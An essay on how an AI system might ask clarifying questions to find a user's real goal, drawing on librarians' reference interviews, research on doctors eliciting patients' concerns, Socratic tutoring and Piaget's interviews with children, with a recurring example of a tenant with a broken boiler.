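# Clarifying Questions Before an AI Answers: What Clinical Interviews and Socratic Questioning Show About Finding a User's Goal

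## Why a request can differ from the goal behind it

People often ask an AI system for one thing while trying to achieve another. For example, a tenant whose boiler broke down three weeks ago might ask a chatbot to write an email to the landlord about it. The chatbot writes a polite, accurate email asking for a prompt repair, but the tenant wants a lower rent for the weeks without heating, which the email doesn't mention. The landlord may well send an engineer the next day, but the tenant will still have paid full rent for those weeks.

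One remedy is for the system to question the user before it answers, as a doctor takes a patient's history or a teacher questions a pupil. Doctors, teachers and librarians have long done this, and researchers have begun to test it with language models. It is less clear how much of the interviewer's method carries over, especially with users who cannot answer because they do not know which facts matter, why they choose as they do, or what they want.

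The request is what the user literally asks for, here an email about a boiler. The goal is what the user wants the answer to achieve, whether or not they have said it or could say it. A request is underspecified when it fits several goals or leaves out facts that the right answer depends on. The tenant's request is underspecified in both ways. Someone who only wants the heating back could make the same request, and it leaves out when the boiler failed and whether the landlord already knows. A clarifying question is one the system asks before it answers, to learn a missing fact, preference or goal.

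An open question lets the person answer in their own words, while a closed question allows only yes, no or a choice from given options. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) illustrates the difference with examples from library chat transcripts. "How are you hoping to use this information?" is open, and "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" is closed. A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "You'd like the boiler fixed as soon as possible, wouldn't you?" The tenant would truthfully say yes, and the rent would not come up. Some requests need no clarifying question. One chat user in the transcripts wanted a particular court form, and the librarian replied with its number and a link.

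### Taylor's four levels of need

Librarians faced this problem long before people could type questions into a computer. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) describes an 1876 paper by Samuel Swett Green, a public librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts. Green urged his colleagues to talk to their readers, and noticed that the less confident ones needed encouragement before they would ask for anything. Librarians now call this conversation the reference interview. The definition in the University of Utah's *Reference Interview* guide allows for the reader's need to differ from the question they first asked.

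The best-known account of that conversation is *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), for which the American librarian Robert Taylor drew on long taped interviews with librarians who served companies and research organisations. Taylor thought the conversation was difficult because the person at the desk has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know."

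Taylor distinguished four levels of need. The visceral need is a gap that the person feels but can't put into words, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The tenant senses that the arrangement with the landlord has become unfair. The conscious need is an ambiguous, rambling description in the person's head, which they might try out on a friend. The tenant might say that the flat is freezing, that the rent went out on the first as usual, and that this surely can't be right. The formalized need is a concrete question, such as whether a tenant can pay less for weeks without heating and how to ask for the reduction. The compromised need is the question the person finally presents, recast to suit the system that will answer it. The tenant thinks chatbots are good at writing emails, and so asks for an email.

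In the libraries Taylor described, the system was a set of files, and people asked for things that files contain, such as a book, a report or a table. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into work on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another person asked to verify that a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. Taylor attributed this partly to embarrassment, because a narrow request hides how little the person knows. People still adapt their requests to the system. Goldin notes that they cut questions down to a few keywords when they use a search box.

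People can also be wrong about what the system knows or will take for granted. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a bank customer who tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately with all the money in the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. Under their formal definition, which they take from earlier work on planning, a stated goal is misaligned with the true one if some sequence of actions, starting from the system's real situation, would achieve everything the person stated but not everything the person wanted. The tenant's request fits this definition too, because an email could get the boiler mended but do nothing about the rent.

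Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can guess a person's full goal when part of it is missing. They gave the models artificial planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, along with the plan the person had in mind, and asked them to name the full goal. With the better of two prompts, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, got the whole goal right in 12% to 52% of the problems it completed, depending on the type of puzzle. In some types, results improved considerably when the models could first question a simulated user, played by another language model. The models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones would presumably guess better. The more serious limitation is that the simulated user was given the full goal and only had to report it, unlike someone with a visceral need.

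Taylor saw the librarian's job as working back from the compromised question to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, and then translating the result into a search. His interviewees gathered five kinds of information to do this, which he called filters: the subject, the person's purpose, their background, how the question maps onto the organisation of the files, and what sort of answer they would accept. He thought purpose was probably the most critical. He observed that people often cannot define what they want but can talk about why they need it. If a chatbot had asked what the landlord should do after reading the email, the user would very likely have mentioned the rent.

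Asking about purpose takes some tact, however. In *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, Dewdney and Michell (1997) explain why a blunt "Why do you want this information?" can bring unproductive or even hostile replies. "Why" is ambiguous, and presumably some people hear a demand to justify themselves. They advise giving the question a context or using neutral questioning, a method that Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published in 1986. A librarian using this method finds out what happened to bring the person to the desk and how an answer would help them, rather than guessing at the topic. Goldin reports that in Dewdney's field research, users received more helpful answers from librarians trained in the method.

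Taylor thought that a user's need could change while the librarian was trying to identify it. He also had about twenty students keep a record of a search of their own choosing. One set out to learn how the amplifier in a particular Philco memory unit worked, ran out of specific material, and changed the question to how amplifiers of that type work in general. For this reason, Taylor contrasted a question, which is open to negotiation, with a command, which presupposes that people know exactly what they want and how the system is organised. *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* (Pikas, 2007) recounts his suggestion that self-service library systems should at least request the user's objective, if only to make the user reflect on it.

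Taylor's article is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Pikas points out that the four levels do not come from the interviews. They appear in Taylor's earlier work, where he partly credits another author for them. The article also does not explain how he chose the librarians or analysed what they told him. The levels are therefore useful for describing the gap between a request and the goal behind it, but they do not show how often that gap occurs. The librarians' stories are better evidence, but they show only that such cases happen.

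### Immediate desires and final goals

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models and which it uses in training them. The document separates a user's immediate desires, the specific outcomes they want from this interaction, from their final goals, the deeper motivations or objectives behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Immediate desires also need interpreting. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content.

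Users also have background desiderata, which are standards they take for granted and might not mention even when spelling out their final goals. For example, a user may expect Claude to keep using the programming language they are already working in. An interviewer who asks only about purpose may not learn about these standards.

Anthropic is more reserved than Taylor's librarians about looking behind a request. One of the librarians recommended being "eternally suspicious" of what people first ask for. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tell it to ask for clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the suspicious librarian asks the user rather than replacing the request with a guess. But the tenant's request for an email about a boiler reads as perfectly clear, so a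 system that asks questions only when it notices an ambiguity would go straight to writing the repair email.

### What questioning depends on

Doctors and teachers ask questions for different purposes. In a clinical interview, a doctor asks about a patient's symptoms, history and worries, and interprets the replies using knowledge the patient lacks. In Socratic questioning, a teacher asks a series of questions that lead pupils to examine their own claims and find the flaws in them. The teacher may already know the answer, since the aim is to change the pupil's thinking. An ask-first chain is a software counterpart, a sequence of model calls that identifies missing information, questions the user, summarizes the replies and only then writes the answer. Its designers can adopt the doctor's purpose or the teacher's, and the choice matters because a user can get a much better email without becoming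 any clearer about their own position.

Questioning works only if the asker knows what to ask, the user can answer, and the exchange leaves the user able to judge the result.

Knowing what to ask takes knowledge of the subject. One of Taylor's librarians needed several exchanges (the spring type? soldered? no, wrapped) to understand what a client meant by a request for material on "contact terminals", and credited practical experience in radio engineering. Another told Taylor that someone with a technical background handles a technical subject in less than half the time. If the tenant's claim to a lower rent depends on when the landlord first learned of the fault, a system that doesn't know this will not ask for the date, however many questions it asks about tone and length. An open question offers some protection because the tenant may happen to mention the date, while closed questions cover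 only the possibilities the asker has already thought of.

A clarifying question works only if the user can answer it. Taylor describes "messengers" who may not know what the information is for, such as a capable researcher sent to the library by a vice president. Radford and Connaway classify such enquiries as imposed queries, which one person frames and another asks, as with a school assignment. Lay users, who lack expert knowledge of the subject, can have similar trouble with their own questions. The tenant may remember ringing the landlord about the boiler but not know that the call matters. Users may also have no answer yet, because people form some preferences, called constructed preferences, only when asked about them. It is optimistic to rely on Taylor's observation that people can at least explain why they need something. That observation came from librarians he had picked partly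 because their clients were highly motivated and critical, and a general chatbot's users are much more varied.

A conversation can go very well without helping the user judge the result. One of Taylor's interviewees, a librarian, had hoped that chemists and engineers who found conflicting published values for the same property would weigh the experiments behind them, but estimated that only about 1% did. Others took the first value they found, averaged them all, or picked whichever best fitted their own figure, despite their technical training. Under the American Library Association's 2023 guidelines, as Goldin summarises them, librarians should help people judge whether information is accurate and authoritative, and confirm at the end that they have met the person's need. Radford and Connaway record several ways to confirm this, including "Does this completely answer your question?" A tenant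 who has just received a fluent email asserting a right to 30% off the rent can sincerely say yes without knowing whether that right exists, and questions about the boiler, the dates and the rent will not have helped the tenant find out.

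## How doctors draw out what patients leave unsaid

Medical textbooks teach a fairly standard order for questioning a patient. The doctor begins with an open question, lets the patient answer without interruption, and asks whether there is something else. The doctor then asks closed questions about particular symptoms and gives a summary that the patient can correct. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded consultations to see how closely doctors follow this order, and they have tested one of its steps in trials.

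The order exists because the first thing a patient mentions is a poor guide to what is wrong. *The predictive value of the presenting complaint* (1983) describes a patient's opening complaint as of limited use in identifying the main problem, which the doctor has to work out from the history, the examination and laboratory results. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) also warns its members not to assume that the first complaint is the one that matters most to the patient, and mentions patients who wait until the end of a visit to report chest pain.

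### The opening question and the patient's account

An open question lets patients describe the problem as they see it, including details the doctor would not have thought to ask about. *Communication in Primary Healthcare* (Barnes and Woods, 2024) reviews 177 studies that analyse recorded consultations line by line. In American visits, patients gave longer accounts after "What can I do for you today?" than after "Sore throat, huh?", and rated the doctor's communication more highly afterwards. Korean doctors most often opened by asking where it hurt, which drew shorter accounts and led more quickly to detailed questioning.

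Visits can go badly wrong when doctors open with information from the notes. On out-of-hours home visits to people with dementia in Britain, doctors began by stating the reason for the visit, which they had taken from a carer's phone call. The patients replied that they had no such symptoms, or that they had not asked for anyone to come. Librarians have the same difficulty with imposed queries, which are questions people ask on someone else's behalf.

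Doctors tend to interrupt soon after patients start talking. Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel's often-quoted 1984 study analyzed 74 visits to an inner-city practice, most of them with trainee doctors. The doctor interrupted in about seven visits out of ten, after an average of 18 seconds, and only one of the 52 interrupted patients finished listing their concerns. *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, 1999) repeated the analysis on 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors, mostly in Colorado. The average time before an interruption was 23 seconds, and patients completed their opening statement in still only 28% of visits, compared with 23% in the earlier study.

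Both studies counted as an interruption any remark that steered the patient towards one topic before they had finished listing their concerns, even a sympathetic "Tell me more about your pain." Marvel and colleagues preferred the word "redirection" for this reason. Doctors usually redirected patients with a closed question, such as when the pain comes on. Even a good question is premature at this point, because the doctor does not yet know whether the pain is what the patient most wants to discuss. Patients who were allowed to finish took only six seconds longer on average than those who were redirected. When the doctor never asked for the patient's concerns, a new one came up late in 35% of visits, compared with 15% when the doctor had asked. Doctors with extra training in counselling and communication let patients finish twice as often as the others, which suggests that the habit can be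 changed.

Results from the most recent large study look worse than earlier ones. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) analysed 112 recordings from clinics in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Clinicians asked about the patient's concerns in 40 visits (36%) and interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Patients who were not interrupted finished stating their concerns in a median of 6 seconds.

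These last two medians describe different patients: the 6 seconds comes from those who finished their statements, and the 11 seconds from those who were interrupted. Singh Ospina and colleagues counted an interruption only if it left the statement incomplete, so no interrupted patient had finished. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) missed this distinction when they argued, in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, that the figures contradict each other because at least half of the patients should have finished within the 11 seconds that doctors wait. But their letter does point to a real weakness in the 6-second figure. Patients with little to say are more likely to finish before the doctor speaks, and many of the completed statements were from people who said they had no concerns. The figure therefore doesn't show how long the interrupted patients needed, and the same caution applies to Marvel's six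 extra seconds. Earlier studies that let patients talk found that they stopped after about a minute and a half on average.

The recordings also came from trials of treatment decision aids, and nearly half were of specialist visits, where the clinician may already know the reason for the referral. Specialists asked about concerns in 20% of visits and primary care clinicians in 49%. The 11-second figure does not show that doctors have become less patient since 1984.

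### "Is there something else?"

Patients usually mention only one problem, even when they speak without interruption, because "What can I do for you today?" sounds like a request for one. But about 40% of patients bring more than one problem to an appointment for a new illness. To learn about the others, textbooks have long recommended asking, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"

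*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the wording matters when doctors ask about further concerns. The researchers recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Patients listed their concerns on a survey before the visit, and the researchers filmed the visit to see which ones the doctor dealt with. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned half the doctors to ask whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address, and half to ask whether there was "something else", as soon as the patient had described the main concern.

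Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" and 53% to "anything else", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency that funded the trial. Compared with ordinary visits, asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, the ones patients had listed but the visit never reached. The difference between "anything else" and ordinary visits was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the trial was too small to show that "anything else" is useless. John Heritage, who led the trial, attributed the result to how English speakers use the two words. People say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a question with "any" is mildly leading because it suggests that the doctor expects a no.

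Neither question made visits longer or brought out more concerns that patients had not listed beforehand. The "something else" question drew out concerns that patients already had in mind and would otherwise have kept to themselves, but it did not help with concerns they had yet to recognise.

A British study did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart, Heritage and colleagues (2018) assigned 21 general practitioners (GPs) to ask about "some other concerns", to ask about "any other concerns", or to carry on as usual, and recorded consultations with 320 patients. Patients discussed about the same number of concerns in all three groups. But only nine patients left without raising something they had planned to raise (three in the usual-care group, four in the "some" group and two in the "any" group), so neither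 question had much room to help. In half of the usual-care recordings, patients raised a further concern unprompted. The GPs had volunteered because they were interested in communication, and 82.5% of the patients reported high health literacy. Such patients may not need the question, and Leydon and colleagues acknowledge that those who do were probably underrepresented.

They also suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than its wording. Their trial cannot show this, because both groups of trained GPs asked early. *Agenda-setting revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) provides better evidence from 407 ordinary American visits with 85 doctors. Doctors sought further concerns in 32% of the visits, but they asked right after the patient had described the main problem in only three. When they asked about other concerns before finishing the history, 11 of 22 patients raised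 something, compared with 12 of 51 when they asked later. Doctors asked "Do you have any questions?" 58 times, almost always late in the visit, and no patient responded with a new medical concern. The number of early questions is small and their timing was not randomized, but the pattern makes sense. By the end of a visit the doctor may be typing or already standing up, and the patient can see that the time for new problems has passed.

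The AAFP advises doctors to keep asking "Is there something else you're concerned about?" until the answer is no. The evidence on repetition is mixed. Marvel and colleagues found that patients raised more concerns in visits where the doctor asked more often, but doctors may also keep asking because a patient has many concerns. In the visits that Robinson and colleagues studied, doctors asked a second or third time in 25 cases and heard nothing new in any of them. But those repeats came later in the visit, so they are not a fair test of asking several times at the start.

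### Concerns that never come up

When doctors ask "Something else?", they are asking about further problems. But much of what patients leave unsaid is about the problem they have already mentioned, including what they fear it is, what they have tried, and which treatment they hope to avoid.

In *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations*, Barry, Bradley and colleagues (2000) studied what patients leave unsaid. They interviewed each patient before a consultation, recorded the consultation, interviewed the doctor the next day, and visited the patient at home a week later. They analysed 35 patients of 20 English GPs in detail. Most had five or more items on their agenda, including ideas about the cause and feelings about treatment as well as symptoms, and only four mentioned everything on it. Of the 33 patients who had symptoms, 24 reported them all. Patients were much less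 likely to mention worries about the diagnosis or the future, their own theories, side effects, their circumstances at home, or that they did not want a prescription.

One mother took her three-year-old daughter to the doctor with a cough. She told the researchers beforehand that she wanted to hear there was no infection, and that she didn't particularly want antibiotics. She didn't tell the doctor either of these things. He assumed she had come for antibiotics, diagnosed an ear infection and prescribed them. In his interview the next day, he said he had realised from her body language that he had misunderstood her, and that he need not have prescribed them. By then the mother had taken the prescription to mean that the infection must be serious, and she gave her daughter the whole course.

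The second case is more troubling because the doctor did most things right. A lorry driver under severe stress told his GP about his eating, his weight, his fear of a heart attack and his low sex drive. He didn't say that he was strongly against antidepressants, which had made him sluggish before. The GP referred him for counselling and also prescribed sleeping tablets. The driver thought the tablets were antidepressants, never collected them, and didn't come back when the GP had asked him to.

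In all 14 consultations that led to a problem of this sort, Barry and colleagues linked at least one problem to something the patient had not said. This count is not conclusive, because 31 of the 35 patients left something out, including most of those whose consultations went well. The case histories are more persuasive because they show how an omission led to its result.

The researchers learned about the unwanted treatments by asking patients questions such as "Is there anything you don't want the doctor to do for you?" and then asking about types of medicine. The word "any" evidently did no harm in an unhurried interview with someone who wasn't prescribing. The setting presumably mattered as well as the question, since patients may worry about wasting a doctor's time or seeming to tell doctors their job. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes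 a woman with lupus who feared that a pain in her side came from her liver, but hesitated to say so in case she seemed to be instructing the GP. Patients like her found it easier to raise such worries when a written form explicitly asked about them before the appointment.

The researchers also showed patients a card listing things people often expect from a doctor, such as reassurance, tests or a referral, and asked which they were expecting. Some patients may have formed an expectation only when they saw it on the card, so the count of unvoiced agenda items could be slightly too high.

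### Closed questions and the list of possible diagnoses

Later in the interview, doctors ask closed questions to find facts that the patient knows but doesn't realize are relevant. A patient with a cough may not think to mention a recent flight or a blood pressure tablet.

The doctor uses the patient's account to form a list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis, and chooses questions based on that list. A question is useful if the patient's likely answer depends on which cause is correct, and most useful if the answer would change what the doctor does next.

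An example with invented numbers shows why some questions help a doctor decide more than others. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that a cough is pneumonia, and would order a chest X-ray if the chance were above 10%. The odds of pneumonia are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that breathlessness at rest is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among other patients with a cough. If the patient says yes to breathlessness, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%, and the doctor orders the X-ray. If coughing at night is only 1.2 times as common in pneumonia, a yes raises the chance from 5% to about 6%, which is still too low for an X-ray. Both questions are about the cough and easy to answer, but only the first is worth asking for this decision. The threshold is lower when missing a disease would do great harm, so doctors ask about blood in the stool or sudden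 weight loss even when a dangerous cause is unlikely.

Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, point out that a run of closed questions can give away the diagnosis the doctor has in mind. "So no fever?", "And this has been going on just three days now?" and a remark about coughing mostly at night all suggest an ordinary cold. Doctors also tend to phrase questions about serious symptoms so that the reassuring answer is the easy one ("You're not coughing up blood, right?"). This phrasing is courteous, and the reassuring answer is usually correct, but a patient who does have the symptom must contradict the doctor to say so.

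Some patients respond to the apparent diagnosis rather than to the question. A parent who was asked whether a boy was coughing a lot answered "Not a lot but it sounds deep", which left open the possibility of a more serious illness. Such answers are associated with unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors are also more likely to think a patient expects antibiotics, and to prescribe them, if the patient says "I'm worried it's strep throat" rather than "I have a sore throat". Barry's patients failed to mention such worries, so a doctor who draws one out still has to avoid mistaking it for a request for antibiotics.

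A 1975 study in the *British Medical Journal* by John Hampton and colleagues is usually cited to show how far a doctor can get by questioning alone. They followed 80 new patients at a medical outpatient clinic. Doctors recorded a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, again after examining the patient, and again after the tests. In 66 cases, the first diagnosis agreed with the one they finally accepted. The examination changed the diagnosis in seven cases and laboratory tests in another seven.

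The doctors in this study had also read a letter from another doctor who had already seen the patient, and the clinic's patients were not a sample of everyone who feels ill. The study therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that about 80% of diagnosis comes from the history. The 14 exceptions also matter, because nothing in a conversation reliably identifies the patients whose diagnosis will change on examination. An interviewer who can only talk, such as an AI system that takes a history by text, therefore cannot simply refer the difficult cases and keep the rest.

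Doctors have other ways to find out what a patient didn't say. In 38% of the British consultations where GPs were working as usual, the GP raised a specific issue after looking at the notes or from knowing the patient's history. During an examination, patients who have described a pain vaguely can guide the doctor's hand to it. A later visit gives the doctor and patient another chance, and a doctor who expects one can treat the most likely cause and see whether the patient improves. The first interview can therefore be incomplete as long as the patient comes back, but the lorry driver did not come back.

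### Summing up for the patient

A summary lets the patient correct mistakes, and it may also bring out something new. Reid and Mash (2014), writing in *African Primary Care Research* for researchers who interview people about health care, explain that a person who hears an accurate summary can stop worrying about whether the interviewer has understood and think about what they have not yet said. They recommend wording the summary tentatively and using the person's own words as far as possible.

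*Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* (Hood-Medland, White and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a Californian clinic. A woman described a fever, a cough and a sore throat, and the doctor checked that these were what she had come to discuss. She agreed, mentioned that her blood-thinning medicine needed checking, and then said that her legs felt restless. The doctor added her legs to the list of things to discuss, and only then asked when the fever had started. The patient later said that she sometimes couldn't stand the feeling in her legs.

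The doctors agreed on a list of topics with the patient before discussing the first one in only 9 of the 83 visits, all with trainee doctors and patients who took opioids for chronic pain. Those nine visits had fewer surprise topics later on, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.3 in a sample of the others, though nine is a small number of visits.

Barnes and Woods cite evidence that summaries can also sometimes discourage patients from saying more, and that summaries of the treatment plan near the end of a visit are designed to get agreement. "So, the penicillin, one pill four times a day" gives little opening to a patient who would rather not take penicillin. The lorry driver's GP could have summarised his stress, eating and weight accurately, and the driver could have agreed with all of it without mentioning antidepressants.

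### Misremembered symptoms and unchanged health

Patients often can't report accurately what has happened to them, even when a doctor draws them out. In his 2002 article "Forgetting, Fabricating, and Telescoping", the psychiatrist Arthur Barsky reviewed research on how people remember illness. Patients forget past symptoms, merge several similar episodes into one, and sometimes recall events that never took place. They also remember events as more recent than they were, which is called telescoping.

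These errors matter most for closed questions, because doctors rely on precise answers. A cough that has lasted three days suggests a cold, while one that has lasted three weeks might need an X-ray. A patient who telescopes will give the wrong figure and believe it. Asking again is unlikely to help, since the patient will rely on the same memory. A dated prescription or an earlier entry in the notes is more useful, just as the tenant with the broken boiler would do better to check the phone's call log than try to remember which day they rang the landlord.

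It is also much easier to show that questioning brings out more concerns than to show that it improves patients' health. Heritage and colleagues counted a concern as met if the visit dealt with it, whether or not the patient recovered any sooner. Singh Ospina and colleagues describe a 2004 study that comes a little closer to measuring health, because it linked a failure to ask about the patient's concerns with a 24% reduction in the doctor's understanding of why the patient had come. Satisfaction is not much help either, since about 95% of patients in the British trial said they were very satisfied, with little difference between the groups. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* (Sierpe, Yen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search found no systematic review of whether agreeing an agenda at the start of a visit improves outcomes, and sets out a plan for one.

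In a large British trial known as 3D, general practices reorganised their care for people with several long-term conditions. Reviews began with a nurse asking which health problems mattered most to the patient. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, an investigation of how practices carried out the programme, found that they delivered this part most reliably, in 99% of cases. The main results, published in 2018, showed that patients felt their care was more centred on them, but their quality of life did not improve. The programme had many other parts, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the question. The investigation does suggest some reasons why the answers might have achieved little. Nurses often rewrote patients' problems in more medical terms, and some staff regarded the concerns as trivial, or as disabilities that nobody could change. A GP complained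 that patients wanted to talk about a bad cold, or the cat dying, when the review was supposed to be about their diabetes.

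## Socratic questioning and Piaget's interviews with children

Doctors mostly ask patients about things the patients already know, even if they wouldn't have thought to mention them. Teachers and therapists use Socratic questioning to change what someone thinks, but the name covers two different practices. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates usually questions people about a belief until they contradict themselves. A modern tutor uses questions to lead a pupil to an answer the tutor already knows. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who interviewed children in the 1920s, asked them questions as a tutor might, but he was trying to learn what they thought without changing their ideas or supplying his own. Most AI systems described as Socratic copy the tutor, but a system that questions users to find out their goals works more like Piaget's interviews.

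### How Socrates refutes a belief

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, Euthyphro answers that the pious is what the gods love and the impious is what they hate. Socrates keeps asking questions, and Euthyphro agrees that the pious and the impious are opposites, that the gods quarrel about what is just and good, and that each god loves what he thinks good and hates the opposite. So some gods love things that others hate. By Euthyphro's definition those things are both pious and impious, and the prosecution of his father may well be one of them.

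Scholars call this kind of refutation an elenchus. It shows that a person's claims cannot all be true, but not which one is false. Euthyphro could have kept his definition and given up his belief that the gods quarrel. Instead he accepts Socrates' suggestion to change the definition to what *all* the gods love.

An elenchus works only on beliefs the person really holds. In the *Protagoras*, Protagoras offers to grant a point just to keep the argument moving, but Socrates refuses because he wants to examine what Protagoras thinks. The questioner doesn't need to know the answer. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates says he has no idea what piety is, and the dialogue ends without a definition.

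### Leading someone to a conclusion

Plato also shows Socrates acting more like a tutor. In the *Meno*, he asks an enslaved boy how to double the area of a square whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, but sees that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries sides of three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws the diagonals and questions the boy until he agrees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates knew the answer from the start, and most of the boy's last replies are a word or two of agreement.

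Educators usually mean this second practice. Degen (2025), in *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI*, adopts a definition in which the teacher "leads" the student through questions to certain answers or understandings. Degen also reproduces Richard Paul's well-known list of six types of Socratic question. Five types ask for clarification or probe the student's assumptions, evidence, viewpoint and implications, and the sixth examines the question itself.

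Rosé, Moore and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, give an example from a course on electricity. A student has tried to measure the voltage across a closed switch. The tutor asks whether the switch is a source of current or a load, such as a light bulb. The student says it is a source. The tutor asks why, accepts part of the explanation, and then asks whether the switch makes electricity flow or only lets it through. A few questions later, the student agrees that a switch is neither a source nor a load and that its two ends do not differ in charge, so there is no voltage to measure. The tutor says "Good" or "Right" along the way. Rosé and colleagues point out that their tutor made little use of proof by contradiction, which Socrates uses on Euthyphro.

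Cognitive therapists question patients in a similar way about beliefs that keep them depressed or anxious. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, describes a client who is sure they looked weird at a party. The therapist might ask what other people said about it, sum up the replies in the client's own words, and then ask how they fit with the original belief. In 1993, Padesky had argued that this questioning should guide discovery, against colleagues who taught it as a way to change clients' minds. The questioning still has a likely result, because the therapist has good reason to expect that nobody at the party noticed anything.

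### How Piaget questioned children

Piaget wanted to know how young children explain things like the sun, the night and dreams. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (Piaget, 1929), he explains why he gave up fixed lists of questions. A child who is asked what makes the sun move may answer that God does, or the wind. But if the child previously thought the sun was alive and moved by itself, the question introduced the idea of an outside agent. Watching children without asking anything has problems too. Children rarely mention explanations that seem obvious to them, and when a child asks a roller whether it has flattened all the big stones, an observer cannot tell whether the child is serious or playing.

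Piaget therefore borrowed the clinical examination from psychiatrists. The interviewer lets the child talk, always has some hypothesis in mind, and varies the questions to test it. The Centre Jean Piaget in Geneva describes the French original, *La représentation du monde chez l'enfant*, as the first book to present this method in detail.

Piaget took his wording from questions that children ask unprompted. One boy of six and a half saw a ball rolling towards an observer and asked, "Does it know you're there?" An interviewer who asks whether a moving thing knows it is moving is therefore using an idea that children raise themselves. Single words could also matter, because for some children the sun "goes along" but doesn't "move". Piaget thought an interviewer needed at least a year of daily practice. "It is so hard not to talk too much when questioning a child," he wrote, and he thought it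 especially hard for teachers.

### Five kinds of reply

Piaget sorted children's replies into five kinds, according to how the child arrived at them. You can't tell from the words alone which kind a reply is. For example, the tenant from earlier asked a chatbot for an email about a broken boiler. If the chatbot asks what the email should achieve and the tenant types, "I want some money off the rent," that reply could be any of the five kinds.

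| Kind of reply | An example from Piaget | What may lie behind the tenant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random: the person is not interested and says whatever comes first | A child too young to add says that 3 and 3 make 100 | The tenant types anything that will make the chatbot get on with the email |
| Romancing: the person invents an answer without really believing it | Bears have four feet because they were naughty and God punished them | The tenant enjoys playing someone who stands up to landlords, and would never ask for the money |
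| Suggested conviction: the question supplies the answer, or the person wants to please | After saying that a fish and a bird are alive, a child says the same of the clouds | The chatbot had asked, "Are you hoping for compensation, such as a lower rent?" |
| Liberated conviction: the question is new, and the person works out an answer from their own ideas | Water rises in a glass because the stone dropped into it is heavy | The tenant had not thought about the rent, but on being asked realises that they have paid in full for a flat without heating |
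| Spontaneous conviction: the person had the answer before the question | The sun follows you when you walk | The tenant decided on this before opening the chatbot |

A suggested conviction is the easiest to detect. Piaget would wait a while and then suggest something different, and the child would usually drop the first answer. Some children change their minds about everything, so he also repeated the question in other words and asked about related matters to see whether the answer was connected to the child's other ideas. Random answers fail these tests even sooner. With the tenant, the chatbot could wait a few messages and then ask whether a firm repair date and the loan of an electric heater would settle things. A tenant who had only gone along with the idea of a lower rent might well say yes. The chatbot could also ask how much money the tenant has in mind, or what they would do if the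 landlord refused. A tenant who has thought about it will probably have at least a rough answer.

Romancing passes these tests, because a child who is making things up defends the story harder when contradicted and can always add details. Piaget could detect it only by comparing many children. An answer was probably not an invention if most children of the same age gave it, if it faded gradually with age, and if traces of it survived in the children's first correct answers. The youngest children told him that workmen had dug the Lake of Geneva and filled it with water. Somewhat older ones kept the workmen but said the water came from the mountains. Some of those who eventually attributed the lake to the rivers still thought that the town must have been there before the lake.

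None of this helps with a single tenant, because tenants have no reason to share a goal the way children of one age may share a theory about lakes. A chatbot can therefore do little to detect a user who makes things up with conviction, although someone who needs the email has less reason to invent answers than a bored six-year-old does.

Children keep both liberated and spontaneous convictions when questioned. To tell the two apart, Piaget looked at what children asked when nobody was interviewing them. He thought it useless to ask children whether they had considered the question before, because they could not say. In the tenant's case, a complaint about the rent in the first message would be good evidence that the tenant already had the goal. If the complaint appeared only in answer to the question, the goal may be a constructed preference, formed while the tenant was replying.

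Piaget valued liberated convictions because they drew on the child's own ideas, but he interpreted them cautiously. When a child said that men had made the sun, he concluded only that the child vaguely connected the sun with people. Interpreted the same way, the tenant's reply would suggest only that they feel they have paid for something they did not get. They may not yet want a particular sum, or may not want it enough to argue for it.

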